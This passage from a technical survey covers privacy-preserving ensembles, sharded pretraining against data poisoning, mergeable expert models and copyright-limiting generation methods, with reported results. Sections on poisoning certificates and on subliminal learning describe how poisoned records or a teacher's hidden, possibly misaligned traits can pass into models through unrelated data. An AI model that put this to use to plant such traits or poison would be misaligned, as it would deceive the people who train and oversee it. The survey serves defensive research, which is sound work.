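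InvisibleInk generated hospital discharge notes using a model with 1.1 billion parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 10. Its output scored 71% to 74% on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles the real ones. InvisibleInk needed 8 to 16 model runs per token, while an earlier method that clipped the whole score needed 64 to 128 for a similar result. The same model scored 68.6% without seeing any private notes, so by this measure the private notes added only a few points.

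*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) takes the median of the scores instead of the average. When the prompts lead to similar scores, adding or removing one prompt hardly moves the median, so the token again adds little privacy loss. The total loss then depends on the private data and the generated text, and the developers learn it only afterward. On news articles, the median gave slightly better text than the average at a reported $\varepsilon$ of 2.5 instead of 10, but the 2.5 applies to one particular output, while the 10 was a limit set in advance.

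Amin and colleagues also group similar documents to make agreement more likely. They take the group centers from public Wikipedia data and assign each private document to the nearest center, so one document can hardly affect where the others go. They use a small part of the privacy budget to choose which centers to keep.

Using prompts avoids training and storing shard models, and deleting a record only means leaving it out of future prompts. But each prompt holds one or a few documents, so the model can imitate their style and subject without learning what it could from a large private collection. Generating each token requires running the model once for every document in the batch. A collection of 1,000 records in batches of 10 yields at most 100 synthetic documents, unless the developers reuse records and accept weaker privacy guarantees. These guarantees also cover only the documents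 in the prompts, so the frozen model can still reveal private text it memorized in pretraining.

### Noise set by disagreement

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, September 2026) returns to training many models, but not on disjoint shards. It uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, which assumes that a known procedure drew the secret at random and limits how much better an attacker can do than by guessing.

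Their collection of 2,064 records contained 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted texts. They drew 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64, and trained one adapter per subset on a frozen GPT-2-small (124 million parameters). The system picks one subset at random and keeps it for the whole deployment, so any given record has a 50% chance of being in the chosen subset. The attacker may know all the records, all 128 models and the whole procedure, but not which subset the system picked.

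The system generates each token in four steps:

1. The public GPT-2 lists its 200 most probable tokens.
2. Each of the 128 models votes for one token on the list.
3. If all the votes agree, the system releases that token.
4. If they don't, the system takes the vote of the picked model alone, adds Gaussian noise to the scores of all the tokens that received votes, and releases the one with the highest score.

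The other 127 models determine only the list of candidates and the amount of noise, whereas in PATE the number of votes for a token decides whether it wins. As it generates tokens, the system also tracks how likely a perfectly informed attacker would consider each subset, and weights the votes accordingly when it sets the noise.

If each token has an information budget of $b$, then $T$ tokens reveal at most $bT$ about which subset the system picked. Membership inference means guessing whether a particular record was in the training data, here the picked subset. The attacker's success rate is at most

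$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{bT}{2}}$$

With $b = 2^{-32}$, this is 51.08% after a million tokens.

All 128 models agreed at 83.4% of positions in held-out text when each voted for its most probable token. Overlap between their training sets helped them agree, since each model trained on half of the collection and any two shared about half of their records. With 128 disjoint shards, each model would have had only 16 articles.

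Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani measured how often the system correctly predicted the next token of real text. In greedy decoding, each model votes for its most probable token. In sampled decoding, the models draw their votes using shared random numbers, much as in Hot PATE.

| | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.16% | 25.56% |
| One model fine-tuned on all the articles | 43.92% | 31.49% |
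| 128 subsets, no noise | 42.81% | 30.68% |
| 128 subsets, $b = 2^{-32}$ | 42.44% | 30.57% |
| Share of the fine-tuning gain kept | 74% | 84% |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from training on half the data, and very little from the noise. Accuracy stayed almost the same when the privacy budget was tightened from $2^{-4}$ to $2^{-32}$, even though the noise grew ten-thousandfold and changed the released token about half the time where the models disagreed. At 70% of those positions, no model had voted for the right token. At the rest, the most popular token was right only about half the time, so choosing another candidate did little harm. A stronger model whose majority was usually right would probably lose more accuracy to the noise.

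Greedy decoding can also make a system look more private than it is. GPT-2 tends to fall into repetitive loops, and once it does, all the models predict the same continuation. In greedy texts of 256 tokens, agreement between the models rose to 96%. Sampling with shared random numbers reduced repetition to about the level of human text without changing the privacy guarantee.

Generating a token took 29.7 milliseconds on one H100 processor, 5.0 times as long as with a single model. Running the 128 models took nearly all of that time, and computing the noise took less than 1%. The processor can run the 128 adapters together because GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards. A model large enough to use the processor's full capacity on its own would probably slow down by much more than a factor of five.

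### The comparison with PMixED

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani reimplemented PMixED and trained it on the same 2,064 records. They set both methods to limit membership inference to 73.11% (an $\varepsilon$ of about 1), a much looser limit than the 51.08% above. "Headroom" in the table is the share of an ensemble's advantage over public GPT-2 that remains after the privacy protections are applied. PMixED has two values, one for a strict conversion of its privacy budget and one for a generous conversion.

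| Tokens released | PAC-private accuracy | PMixED accuracy | PAC-private headroom | PMixED headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.9% | 25.6% to 26.4% | 98% | 33% to 56% |
| 10,000 | 30.9% | 24.7% to 25.1% | 98% | 9% to 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.9% | 24.4% to 24.5% | 98% | 1% to 3% |

Public GPT-2 scored 24.4%, so after a million tokens PMixED had almost no advantage over it. To stay within its privacy budget, PMixED selected shard models so rarely that the public model alone produced 85% to 98% of the tokens.

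The small collection put PMixED at a disadvantage. Flemings and colleagues used 80 shards, but that would have left only about 26 articles per shard in this collection, so the comparison used at most 32 shards, with about 64 articles each. PMixED's best settings used all 32 shards in every run shown in the table, which suggests that more shards, with enough data to fill them, would have improved its results. The test also used only one collection, one small model and one random draw of the subsets.

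The two guarantees also limit different things, which matching them on membership inference hides. Differential privacy limits how far the output can differ from what the system would have produced without a given record (or, in PMixED, a whole shard), and the limit holds for any data. PAC privacy limits what the output reveals about which of 128 known subsets was picked at random. A record outside the picked subset is still in 64 others, and the models trained on those still vote. The proof leaves out what their votes reveal about the collection because it assumes the attacker already knows every record in it, though a real attacker usually wouldn't.

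### Hidden membership and a string that still came out

The adapters didn't memorize the planted texts, called canaries. In a separate test with larger adapters, a canary's key token was never a model's most likely prediction, even after the canary was repeated 4,096 times. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore simulated perfect memorization by making the 64 models whose subsets contained a canary vote for its key token. Each trial released one token.

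Without noise, the output revealed almost perfectly whether the picked subset contained the canary. At a budget of $2^{-4}$, the key token appeared 26 to 28 percentage points more often when the subset contained the canary. At $2^{-16}$, the output no longer detectably revealed membership, but the token still appeared in 49% to 51% of trials, whether or not the canary was in the subset.

An even split of votes seems to explain this, since 64 models voted for the canary and 64 didn't. For a disagreement between two tokens, one with a share $p$ of the votes, the noise formula gives the picked model's choice a probability of

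$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{b}{2p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With $p = 1/2$, this predicts a difference of 28 points at $2^{-4}$ and 0.4 points at $2^{-16}$, close to what the tests found.

However, the same formula shows that the token came out mainly because of the noise, not because each record was placed in half the subsets. If only one of the 128 models had memorized the canary and the other 127 agreed on a different token, the canary would still appear about 49% of the time at a budget of $2^{-16}$. The noise at that budget is so large that every token with at least one vote has nearly the same chance. Placement matters more at looser budgets. At $2^{-4}$, a canary with a single vote would appear only about 3% of the time.

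Anyone who saw the canary would learn that it was somewhere in the collection, but not whether it was in the picked half. Differential privacy does limit reproduction of a secret that appears in only one record. If a model trained without a nine-digit number would produce it with probability one in a billion, a model trained with it at an $\varepsilon$ of 8 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ would produce it with probability at most about 13 in a million. The methods introduced from 2023 onward for copyrighted text limit reproduction directly.

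The canary test released single tokens, so it doesn't measure how often whole passages would appear. If every token of a ten-token string were contested in this way, the full string would appear about once in a thousand attempts. Ordinary prose is more likely to appear in full, because tokens that all the models can predict would appear every time. Unusual strings may be less likely to appear, because a token outside the public model's top 200 can never be released. That rule blocked all the canaries made of improbable tokens.

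By contrast, in a majority vote over disjoint shards, the canary would lose by 49 to 1 if one of 50 shard models had memorized it and the other 49 agreed on another token. Even with PATE's noise at a standard deviation of 5, it would almost never win.

The harder case is when each shard has a different private answer to the same question. If a prompt asks for a patient's ID number, each model may give a different one, and no number may get more than one vote. A plain vote with no minimum count would still release one of them, so Cohen and colleagues require the system to be able to return nothing when no token has enough support.

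## 2022 to 2026: pretraining on separate shards and combining the models

The private ensembles in the previous section split only the data added after pretraining, so their shard models all share whatever the base model learned. Developers who wanted to isolate the pretraining text too would have to split it and train each model from scratch on its own shard.

### How small the models become

Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. If developers split that corpus and keep the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each shard supports a much smaller model:

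| Shards | Tokens per model | Parameters per model | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 100% |
| 10 | 26 billion | 1.3 billion | 10% |
| 501 | 0.52 billion | 26 million | 0.2% |

With 501 shards, 250 poisoned documents would leave a majority of the models untouched even if each document reached a different shard. But each model would be about a fifth the size of GPT-2-small.

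Training compute falls because it is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. With $k$ shards, each of the $k$ models has $N/k$ parameters and trains on $D/k$ tokens, so the total is proportional to

$$k \cdot \frac{N}{k} \cdot \frac{D}{k} = \frac{ND}{k}$$

Developers could use the savings to train larger models. Training ten models with 13 billion parameters each on 26 billion tokens each takes the same compute as training the single model, but generating a token with all ten would take ten times as much computation. If each model is instead a tenth of that size, the ten have 13 billion parameters in total, and generating a token takes about as much arithmetic as with the single model. However, small networks use the hardware less efficiently, as Wang and Feizi's image experiments showed.

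The larger cost is that each model learns less. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured how loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) falls as the amount of training text grows. Taking the middle of the ranges they report for the fitted curves, ordinary training on $D$ billion tokens gives a loss of roughly

$$L(D) \approx 1.93 + 1.82\left(\frac{0.2}{D}\right)^{0.235}$$

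The corresponding perplexities are about 10 for the whole corpus, 12 for a tenth of it and 29 for one of 501 shards. The first two figures are extrapolations, since the runs used between 0.2 and 1.6 billion tokens. Still, the figures suggest that each model would lose a moderate amount of capability with ten shards and a great deal with 501.

A larger corpus would help, but giving each of 501 models 260 billion tokens would take 130 trillion tokens. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also low by current standards. Kim and colleagues note that developers who want a model that is cheap to run train on as many as 2,000. At that ratio, even a model with 26 million parameters would need 52 billion tokens, a hundred times what its shard would hold.

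### Splitting by subject or at random

Researchers have trained language models separately and combined them, mostly to avoid the constant communication between processors that ordinary training needs. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) used text from eight subject areas, including US court opinions and web text. They used half of the training compute to train a seed model on all eight, then made eight copies of it and trained each copy, called an expert, on a different subject without communication between them. To predict the next token, the system averages the experts' probabilities, giving more weight to those that have better predicted the text so far.

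They also tried the method without a seed model, and with the data split randomly instead of by subject. All the designs in this table had the same training budget, and each model had 1.3 billion parameters. The numbers are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Design | Subjects in the training data | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Eight subject experts, shared seed | 13.0 | 16.3 |
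| Eight subject experts, no seed | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Eight models on random splits, shared seed | 17.4 | 20.4 |

The experts without a seed come closest to full isolation, because they shared only their random starting weights, which contain no data. Together they still did better than the single model, though they had eight times as many parameters to run.

The result for random splits is more discouraging for poisoning defenses, because assigning records by a hash amounts to splitting them at random. Eight models trained on random splits did worse together than a single model, even when half of the training was shared. Li and colleagues suspect that the eight models make many of the same mistakes, so combining them corrects few of those mistakes.

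Splitting by subject avoids that loss, but it makes the vote much easier to attack because the system gives most of the weight to the few experts trained on the subject. On a legal question, the expert trained on court opinions may supply nearly the whole answer, so an attacker needs to poison only that expert's data. A majority vote protects an answer only if many models learned it independently, but these experts are useful because they learned different things.

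In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) found the subjects automatically by grouping documents with similar vocabulary. Their method, c-BTM, starts every expert from OPT-1.3B, an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained up to 128 experts on 168 billion more tokens of web text in total. Sixteen groups gave the lowest perplexity at that budget, though 128 groups still did better than continuing to train one model on all the data. With random groups, the ensemble did worse than the single model, and the gap widened as the number of groups grew.

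On six text-classification tasks, the single model averaged 66.2% accuracy, all 16 experts together averaged 69.9%, and the one most relevant expert averaged 65.4%. Using only the four most relevant experts gave 68.8%, which is most of the improvement that all 16 gave over the single model.

The c-BTM models all start from OPT, so isolation covers only the text they train on afterward. Grouping documents by similarity could also break isolation if one record affected which shard others were assigned to. Gururangan and colleagues computed the group centers from about 384,000 of the corpus's 393 million documents, then assigned each document to its nearest center. A record outside that sample can't change another record's shard. Computing the centers from public text, as Amin and colleagues did to group private prompts, would make this true of every record in the corpus.

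### Experts that data owners can withdraw

FlexOlmo is a language model designed for organizations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built it as a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. The training has three steps:

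1. The developers pretrain a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a new expert to every layer and trains it on 50 billion tokens of their own data. The owner also trains the part of the router that decides when to use the new expert, and leaves everything else frozen.
3. The developers put all the experts into one network. The full version has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token.

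The frozen public model keeps the experts compatible with each other, although their owners never exchange data. It also means that most of the training is shared. Text in the trillion public tokens affects every answer, and only the owners' data is isolated.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven closed datasets, including news, code and academic papers. Across 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 points and the combined model 52.4. The best Branch-Train-Merge ensemble scored 47.6, and none of the seven experts alone scored higher than the public model. (The paper's abstract gives the gain over the public model as 41%, but the averages in its results table imply 24%.)

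A smaller test with four datasets gives a better idea of how much keeping the data apart lowers performance. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture of experts trained jointly on all four datasets scored 46.3 with the same compute as FlexOlmo, which covered only half as much data, and 51.5 with twice the compute, which covered the same amount of data as FlexOlmo.

An owner who wants to leave can have their expert removed without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. The removal is complete only if the owner's text was not also in the public corpus. Li and colleagues set the same condition for removing an expert from Branch-Train-Merge, but their main design doesn't meet it because the seed model was trained on all eight subjects.

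An optional step in FlexOlmo creates another exception. Each owner picks public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developers tune the router on all the selections. Because the selections depend on the private data, an owner's dataset still influences the rest of the router after that owner leaves. Skipping the step avoids this but lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3. Repeating the tuning without the departed owner's selection would also remove the influence.

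Removing an expert deletes a whole dataset. To delete one document and keep the rest, the owner would have to retrain the expert on up to 50 billion tokens, unless they had saved checkpoints as SISA does.

Training an expert separately doesn't stop it from reproducing what it memorized while it remains in the model. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and had it generate ten continuations per document. The public model reproduced 0.1% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% for the combined model. The router tends to send mathematical text to the expert that trained on it, which is also the expert most likely to have memorized it. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of private data train their experts with differential privacy.

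Isolation is harder to keep when training also changes how a model behaves. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to later training stages, with separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Freezing the shared layers made the experts much worse at these stages, so the researchers let each expert's training change those layers and then averaged the resulting versions. They also trained the router on examples from every subject. The combined model averaged 49.1 points across seven categories, slightly below the 50.5 for retraining one model on everything. However, a record used to train one expert can now influence the layers that all of them use.

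### Several models trained on the same data

Several small models can do better than one large one when data are scarce. Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text and averaged the models' scores for each token. The models differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Adding models lowered the loss toward an estimated limit of 3.34, while enlarging a single model, with well-tuned training, lowered it only toward 3.43. An ensemble of three models was enough to beat 3.43. Using larger models and better settings lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.17.

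These ensembles don't isolate data, because every model trains on all the tokens. A poisoned or private record can affect every model, so even a unanimous vote would not certify that the output is unaffected by that record.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain which errors such an ensemble can remove. On 100 million tokens, four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, at the same training cost. In the simplified model they analyze, the expected squared error of $E$ models is

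$$C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E}$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one model, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. Adding models shrinks only the second term. Errors that come from the shared data are part of $C_{\text{cross}}$, so they remain however many models there are.

If the models train on separate shards, the errors caused by each shard's quirks would be less alike and should partly cancel when the models are combined. But each model would make more errors, because it learned from less text. In the random splits of Branch-Train-Merge, the extra errors evidently outweighed the benefit of cancellation.

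A developer can still use Kim and colleagues' methods inside each shard. Several models can train on the same shard and have their combined output count as one vote, so each record still affects only that shard's vote. Rezaei and colleagues got their largest gain on images this way. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with unlimited compute, their full method does as well as ordinary training on about five times as much data. They tested amounts of text close to what one of 501 shards would hold. By the formula above, their method would lower the perplexity for such a shard from about 29 to between 18 and 19, still well above the 10 for the whole corpus.

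The best ensemble they trained used five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Training five such models for each of 501 shards would also mean running 2,505 models, with 3.5 trillion parameters in total.

Distillation could shrink this again. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter student on the original text and text generated by eight models of the same size. The student kept 83% of the improvement. If each shard had its own student, trained only on that shard's text and its models' output, every record would still affect only one vote. The system would need to run 501 students with 150 billion parameters in total.

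### What a single model keeps

To avoid running many models at all, developers would have to merge the shards' knowledge into one network. They could distill all the shard models into one student, average their weights, or route each input to a few of them. Each option keeps different guarantees:

| | Privacy of noisy votes | Exact deletion | Poisoning certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Kept | Lost, unless the student's training labels stay the same or it is retrained | Kept only if every training label is certified |
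| Weight averaging | Lost | Kept if the average is recomputed | Lost |
| Routing | Lost | Kept if the shared parts never depended on the record | Lost |

As in PATE, distillation preserves privacy if the student learns only from public inputs and noisy labels. The guarantee disappears if the student also trains on the original text, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Leaving that text out may reduce quality, because Kim and colleagues credit the mixture of real and generated text with keeping their students from getting worse.

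Exact deletion usually doesn't carry over to a student model distilled from the ensemble. Suppose Jane Smith asks a provider to delete her record after it has distilled 50 shard models into a student. Retraining her shard's model removes her record from the ensemble, but the student learned from labels that the old model helped determine. The provider must relabel the student's training inputs with the new ensemble. If any label changes, it has to retrain the student. If none changes and the student's training is deterministic, it can keep the student, because retraining would produce exactly the same one.

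The same reasoning applies to poisoning. If every label has a certified radius of at least eight, up to eight changes to the private data cannot alter the student's training set. The student and all its later answers would then be the same with or without the poison, even on inputs that nobody had certified. However, this guarantee fails if even one label has a radius of zero, and a large training set will almost certainly contain some.

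Discarding the labels with small margins doesn't solve this, because poison could push a margin below the cutoff and so change which labels the student sees. The condition is even harder to meet with generated text, because a single changed token can alter the rest of a document, so every token in the student's training text would need a certificate. Training the student on averaged probabilities instead of votes would make this kind of certificate impossible, because any change to one shard model changes the average slightly.

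### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking a student model's training text for harmful content can fail to protect the student. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on these lists, which contained no reference to cats, and the student often came to prefer cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

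In these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same weights. According to Cloud and colleagues' theory, when the two share a starting point, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data also tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a single training step, and warns that a student could inherit a teacher's misalignment from data that contain no misaligned text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a shift in its internal activations that pushes its behavior toward the teacher's trait.

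*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models that started from different weights, where Cloud and colleagues had found none. It used small models with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than any student in a control group, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded the controls, by a median of only 0.8 points, though one rose by 61. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures.

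The frequencies of the numbers alone can be enough for transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared just as often but in no meaningful order. For the 160-million-parameter models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer. Transfer also occurred when training updated all of the student's weights, so it doesn't require low-rank adapters (LoRA), despite the title of the paper *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

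Sharded ensembles can easily create the conditions for strong transfer. If the shard models all come from one seed model, a developer will probably start the student from that seed too. Tang and colleagues tested single teachers, so it isn't known how much an ensemble would weaken the effect. The rule for combining the outputs should matter. If one of 50 shard models has a bad trait and the student learns from averaged probabilities, that model contributes a fiftieth of every training signal. With a majority vote, the trait changes the student's training data only where it changes the winner. A trait shared by most of the shard models would reach the student under either rule. Starting the student from different weights would probably reduce the transfer, but Tang and colleagues' results show that this doesn't reliably prevent it.

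### Averaging weights and routing inputs

Averaging the shard models' weights produces one network the size of a single shard model, but it works well only if the models are still similar. When Li and colleagues trained experts without a shared seed model, the averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands, even though the same experts worked well as an ensemble. With a seed model and equal weights, averaging eight 1.3-billion-parameter experts gave a perplexity of 18.0 on the training subjects, worse than a single model's 14.2. Giving more weight to the experts most relevant to each subject lowered it to 13.4, close to the ensemble's 13.0.

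Long separate training can make models too different to average well, even when they start from the same model. In Morrison and colleagues' tests, the averaged model scored 36.9 when the experts had only short training on their own subjects, and 6.5 when they had also trained longer on large collections of subject text. The starting model scored 31.3. Averaging therefore works best when most of the training is shared, which is also when isolation protects the least data.

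If all the models have equal weight in the average, the provider can delete a record by retraining the shard model that used it and computing the average again. The result is the same as if the record had never been in that shard. If the weights in the average depend on the data, the provider has to recompute them too. In both cases, the seed model must never have trained on the record.

Averaging offers no comparable protection against poisoning. If poison changes one shard model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the average of $k$ models moves by

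$$\frac{\theta' - \theta}{k}$$

Dividing by $k$ when averaging the weights doesn't limit one model's influence in the worst case, because its weights can move arbitrarily far, whereas in a vote even the most extreme model has only one vote. The average also has no privacy guarantee unless the owners add noise to their own training, because the privacy guarantee of a noisy vote covers only the released answers, not the models' weights.

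Routing keeps the experts separate but runs only a few of them for each input. A provider can delete a record by retraining or removing one expert, provided that the router and any shared layers never depended on that record. This doesn't work for *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), which combines separately trained models into a mixture of experts, averages their other layers and then trains the whole network, so a record can influence parts of the model outside the expert that first learned from it. To delete a record in Morrison and colleagues' design, the provider would also have to average the shared layers again and retrain the router, which needs only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples.

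A poisoning certificate needs many models to answer the same question, and routing is efficient because it avoids that. If the router sends a prompt to one expert, a single poisoned record in that expert's data could, in the worst case, determine the answer. FlexOlmo runs four experts in each layer, but the network blends their outputs before passing them to the next layer, so there are no separate votes to count. Each FlexOlmo data owner also trains the part of the router that decides when to use their expert. A malicious owner could try to attract prompts on other owners' subjects and influence answers unrelated to the data they were supposed to contribute.

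## 2023 to 2026: limits on reproducing copyrighted text

A model trained on a separate shard can still reproduce text it memorized from that shard, as FlexOlmo's mathematics expert did. A model can also reproduce training text even when the training method hides whether a record was in the data, as the canary test of the PAC-private system showed. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed a direct limit on reproduction, defined by comparing a model with one that never saw the protected work.

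### Near access-freeness

To win a copyright case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues built their definition, near access-freeness, around the same two ideas. For each protected work $C$, they take a "safe" model that trained without access to $C$. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

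$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

The same limit then applies to any group of outputs, such as all those similar enough to infringe. If the safe model would produce one of them with probability $2^{-200}$, a model with $k = 10$ does so with probability at most $2^{-190}$. A model trained without a long work should almost never reproduce it by chance. The exception is when the prompt already contains the work, which Vyas and colleagues compare to pasting the text into a word processor.

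Unlike differential privacy, near access-freeness limits only increases in probability and requires no added noise. It also allows a few bits to leak, because copyright protects a particular expression and not the information in it.

### Keeping what both models would write

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Two models are enough if each work appears in only one record. The developers split the data into two halves and train $q_1$ on one and $q_2$ on the other, so for any given work, one of the two models never saw it. The combined model samples each output in proportion to the smaller of its two probabilities:

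$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the minimums over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $p$ can't exceed $q_1/Z$ or $q_2/Z$, the definition holds with $k = \log_2(1/Z)$. The smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is $(a + b - |a - b|)/2$, so

$$Z = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |q_1(y \mid x) - q_2(y \mid x)| = 1 - \text{TV}$$

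where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. Therefore $k$ is at most $-\log_2(1 - \text{TV})$.

Suppose each model reproduces a protected work from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and otherwise both draw from the same collection of harmless texts. Then TV is 0.5 and the bound is one bit. The minimum is zero for both protected works, because each has a probability of zero under one of the models. After rescaling, the combined model produces only harmless texts, each twice as often as either model would. Averaging the two models instead would give a model that still reproduces one of the two works half the time.

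Under this rule, either model can veto a text, an idea that consensus sampling later extended to larger groups of models.

### Why long texts weaken the bound

Two models overlap less as the text gets longer, because small differences at each token multiply. The sum of $\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$ over all possible next tokens is 1 for identical models. Suppose it is 0.99 at every step. The smaller of two probabilities never exceeds the square root of their product, so the overlap $Z$ over $n$ tokens is at most $0.99^n$. This limit is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the bound on $k$ is at least 14.5 bits.

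How much this matters depends on the work's surprisal, which is $S$ bits if the safe model produces the work with probability $2^{-S}$. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) proves that a limit of $k$ bits guarantees nothing about a work whose surprisal is $k$ bits or less. A 1,000-token passage can easily have a surprisal of thousands of bits, so losing 14.5 of them would be harmless.

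The more serious problem is that nobody can compute the minimum for every possible long text. Vyas and colleagues therefore also tried applying the rule to one token at a time, but this version can fail on memorized text. Suppose $q_1$ has memorized a passage and gives its next token a probability of 99.9%, while $q_2$ gives it 20%. The minimum for that token is 20%, and the minimums for all other tokens add up to at most 0.1%. After rescaling, the combined model gives the memorized token a probability of at least 99.5%. Over 100 such tokens, it would reproduce the passage at least 61% of the time, compared with a probability of about $10^{-70}$ for $q_2$ alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each token uses up about 2.3 bits, nearly all of its surprisal under $q_2$.

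The bound on $k$ is much smaller for typical tokens. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on two disjoint parts of C4, a large collection of web text. The average bound per token was 13% of the average surprisal for models with 125 million parameters and 7% for models with 350 million. These averages are a poor guide to memorized passages, because the two models differ most on them. If every passage behaved like the average, the chance of copying would still fall exponentially with length.

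The combined models also predicted text slightly better than either half-data model, with a loss of 3.16 instead of 3.2 at the larger size. The experiment didn't compare them with a single model trained on both halves, and it didn't measure copying.

### Rejecting whole outputs

Vyas and colleagues' black-box method, CP-k, avoids the problem with single tokens by judging complete outputs. It can use any model $p$, including one trained on all the data:

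1. It samples a complete output $y$ from $p$.
2. It computes $\log_2(p(y \mid x)/q_i(y \mid x))$ for each of the two shard models.
3. If both values are at most a chosen threshold $k$, it releases the output. Otherwise it tries again.

If a share $\nu$ of the outputs pass the test, those released satisfy the definition with $k + \log_2(1/\nu)$ bits. A stricter threshold lowers $k$ but rejects more outputs, which takes more computation and moves the results further from what $p$ would normally produce. A smoother version of the test, applied to outputs from $q_1$ with a threshold of zero, reproduces the minimum rule exactly. Its acceptance rate is the overlap $Z$, so the 1,000-token example would need more than 23,000 attempts per answer.

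Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on image generators. They added copies of two pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set until the copies made up about 2% of it, and put each picture's copies in a separate shard. A model trained on the whole set often reproduced both pictures. With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-k rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 released images was a copy.

Even with a factor as large as $2^{500}$, the guarantee may rule out exact copies, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce any particular CIFAR-10 image with a probability of only about $2^{-7680}$. Its implications for close imitations are less clear, since there are far more of them. In this experiment, the threshold worked mainly because the copied images' scores were clearly separated from all the others.

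### CP-Fuse

CP-Fuse generates one token at a time but takes account of everything written so far. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, give the two shard models new weights at each step:

$$\log p(y_t) = \alpha_t \log q_1(y_t) + \beta_t \log q_2(y_t) + \gamma_t$$

The constant $\gamma_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The system searches a grid of values for the $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ that minimize the largest distance between the combined model and any one shard model, measured over the whole text so far.

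If the text has become much more probable under $q_1$ than under $q_2$, $q_1$ may have memorized it, and the weight shifts toward $q_2$. Abad and colleagues prove that the next token is then either chosen so that the text is expected to become equally probable under both models, or drawn from $q_2$ alone. This makes it hard for either model to dominate for long, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on $k$.

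To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, using Llama 2 for mathematics abstracts and stories and StarCoder for Python code. Each model memorized its own 3,000 examples by training on them for 50 passes. They then prompted the system with the beginnings of training examples. The table shows the length in characters of exact matches, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs. The ranges cover the two shards.

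| Method | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the text | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 |
| Instruction not to copy | 1,361–1,373 | 1,005–1,023 | 1,092–1,118 |
| Filter that blocks exact copying (MemFree) | 157–165 | 99–111 | 59–64 |
| Equal weights at every token | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 |
| CP-Fuse | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 |
| Model trained only on the other shard | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 |

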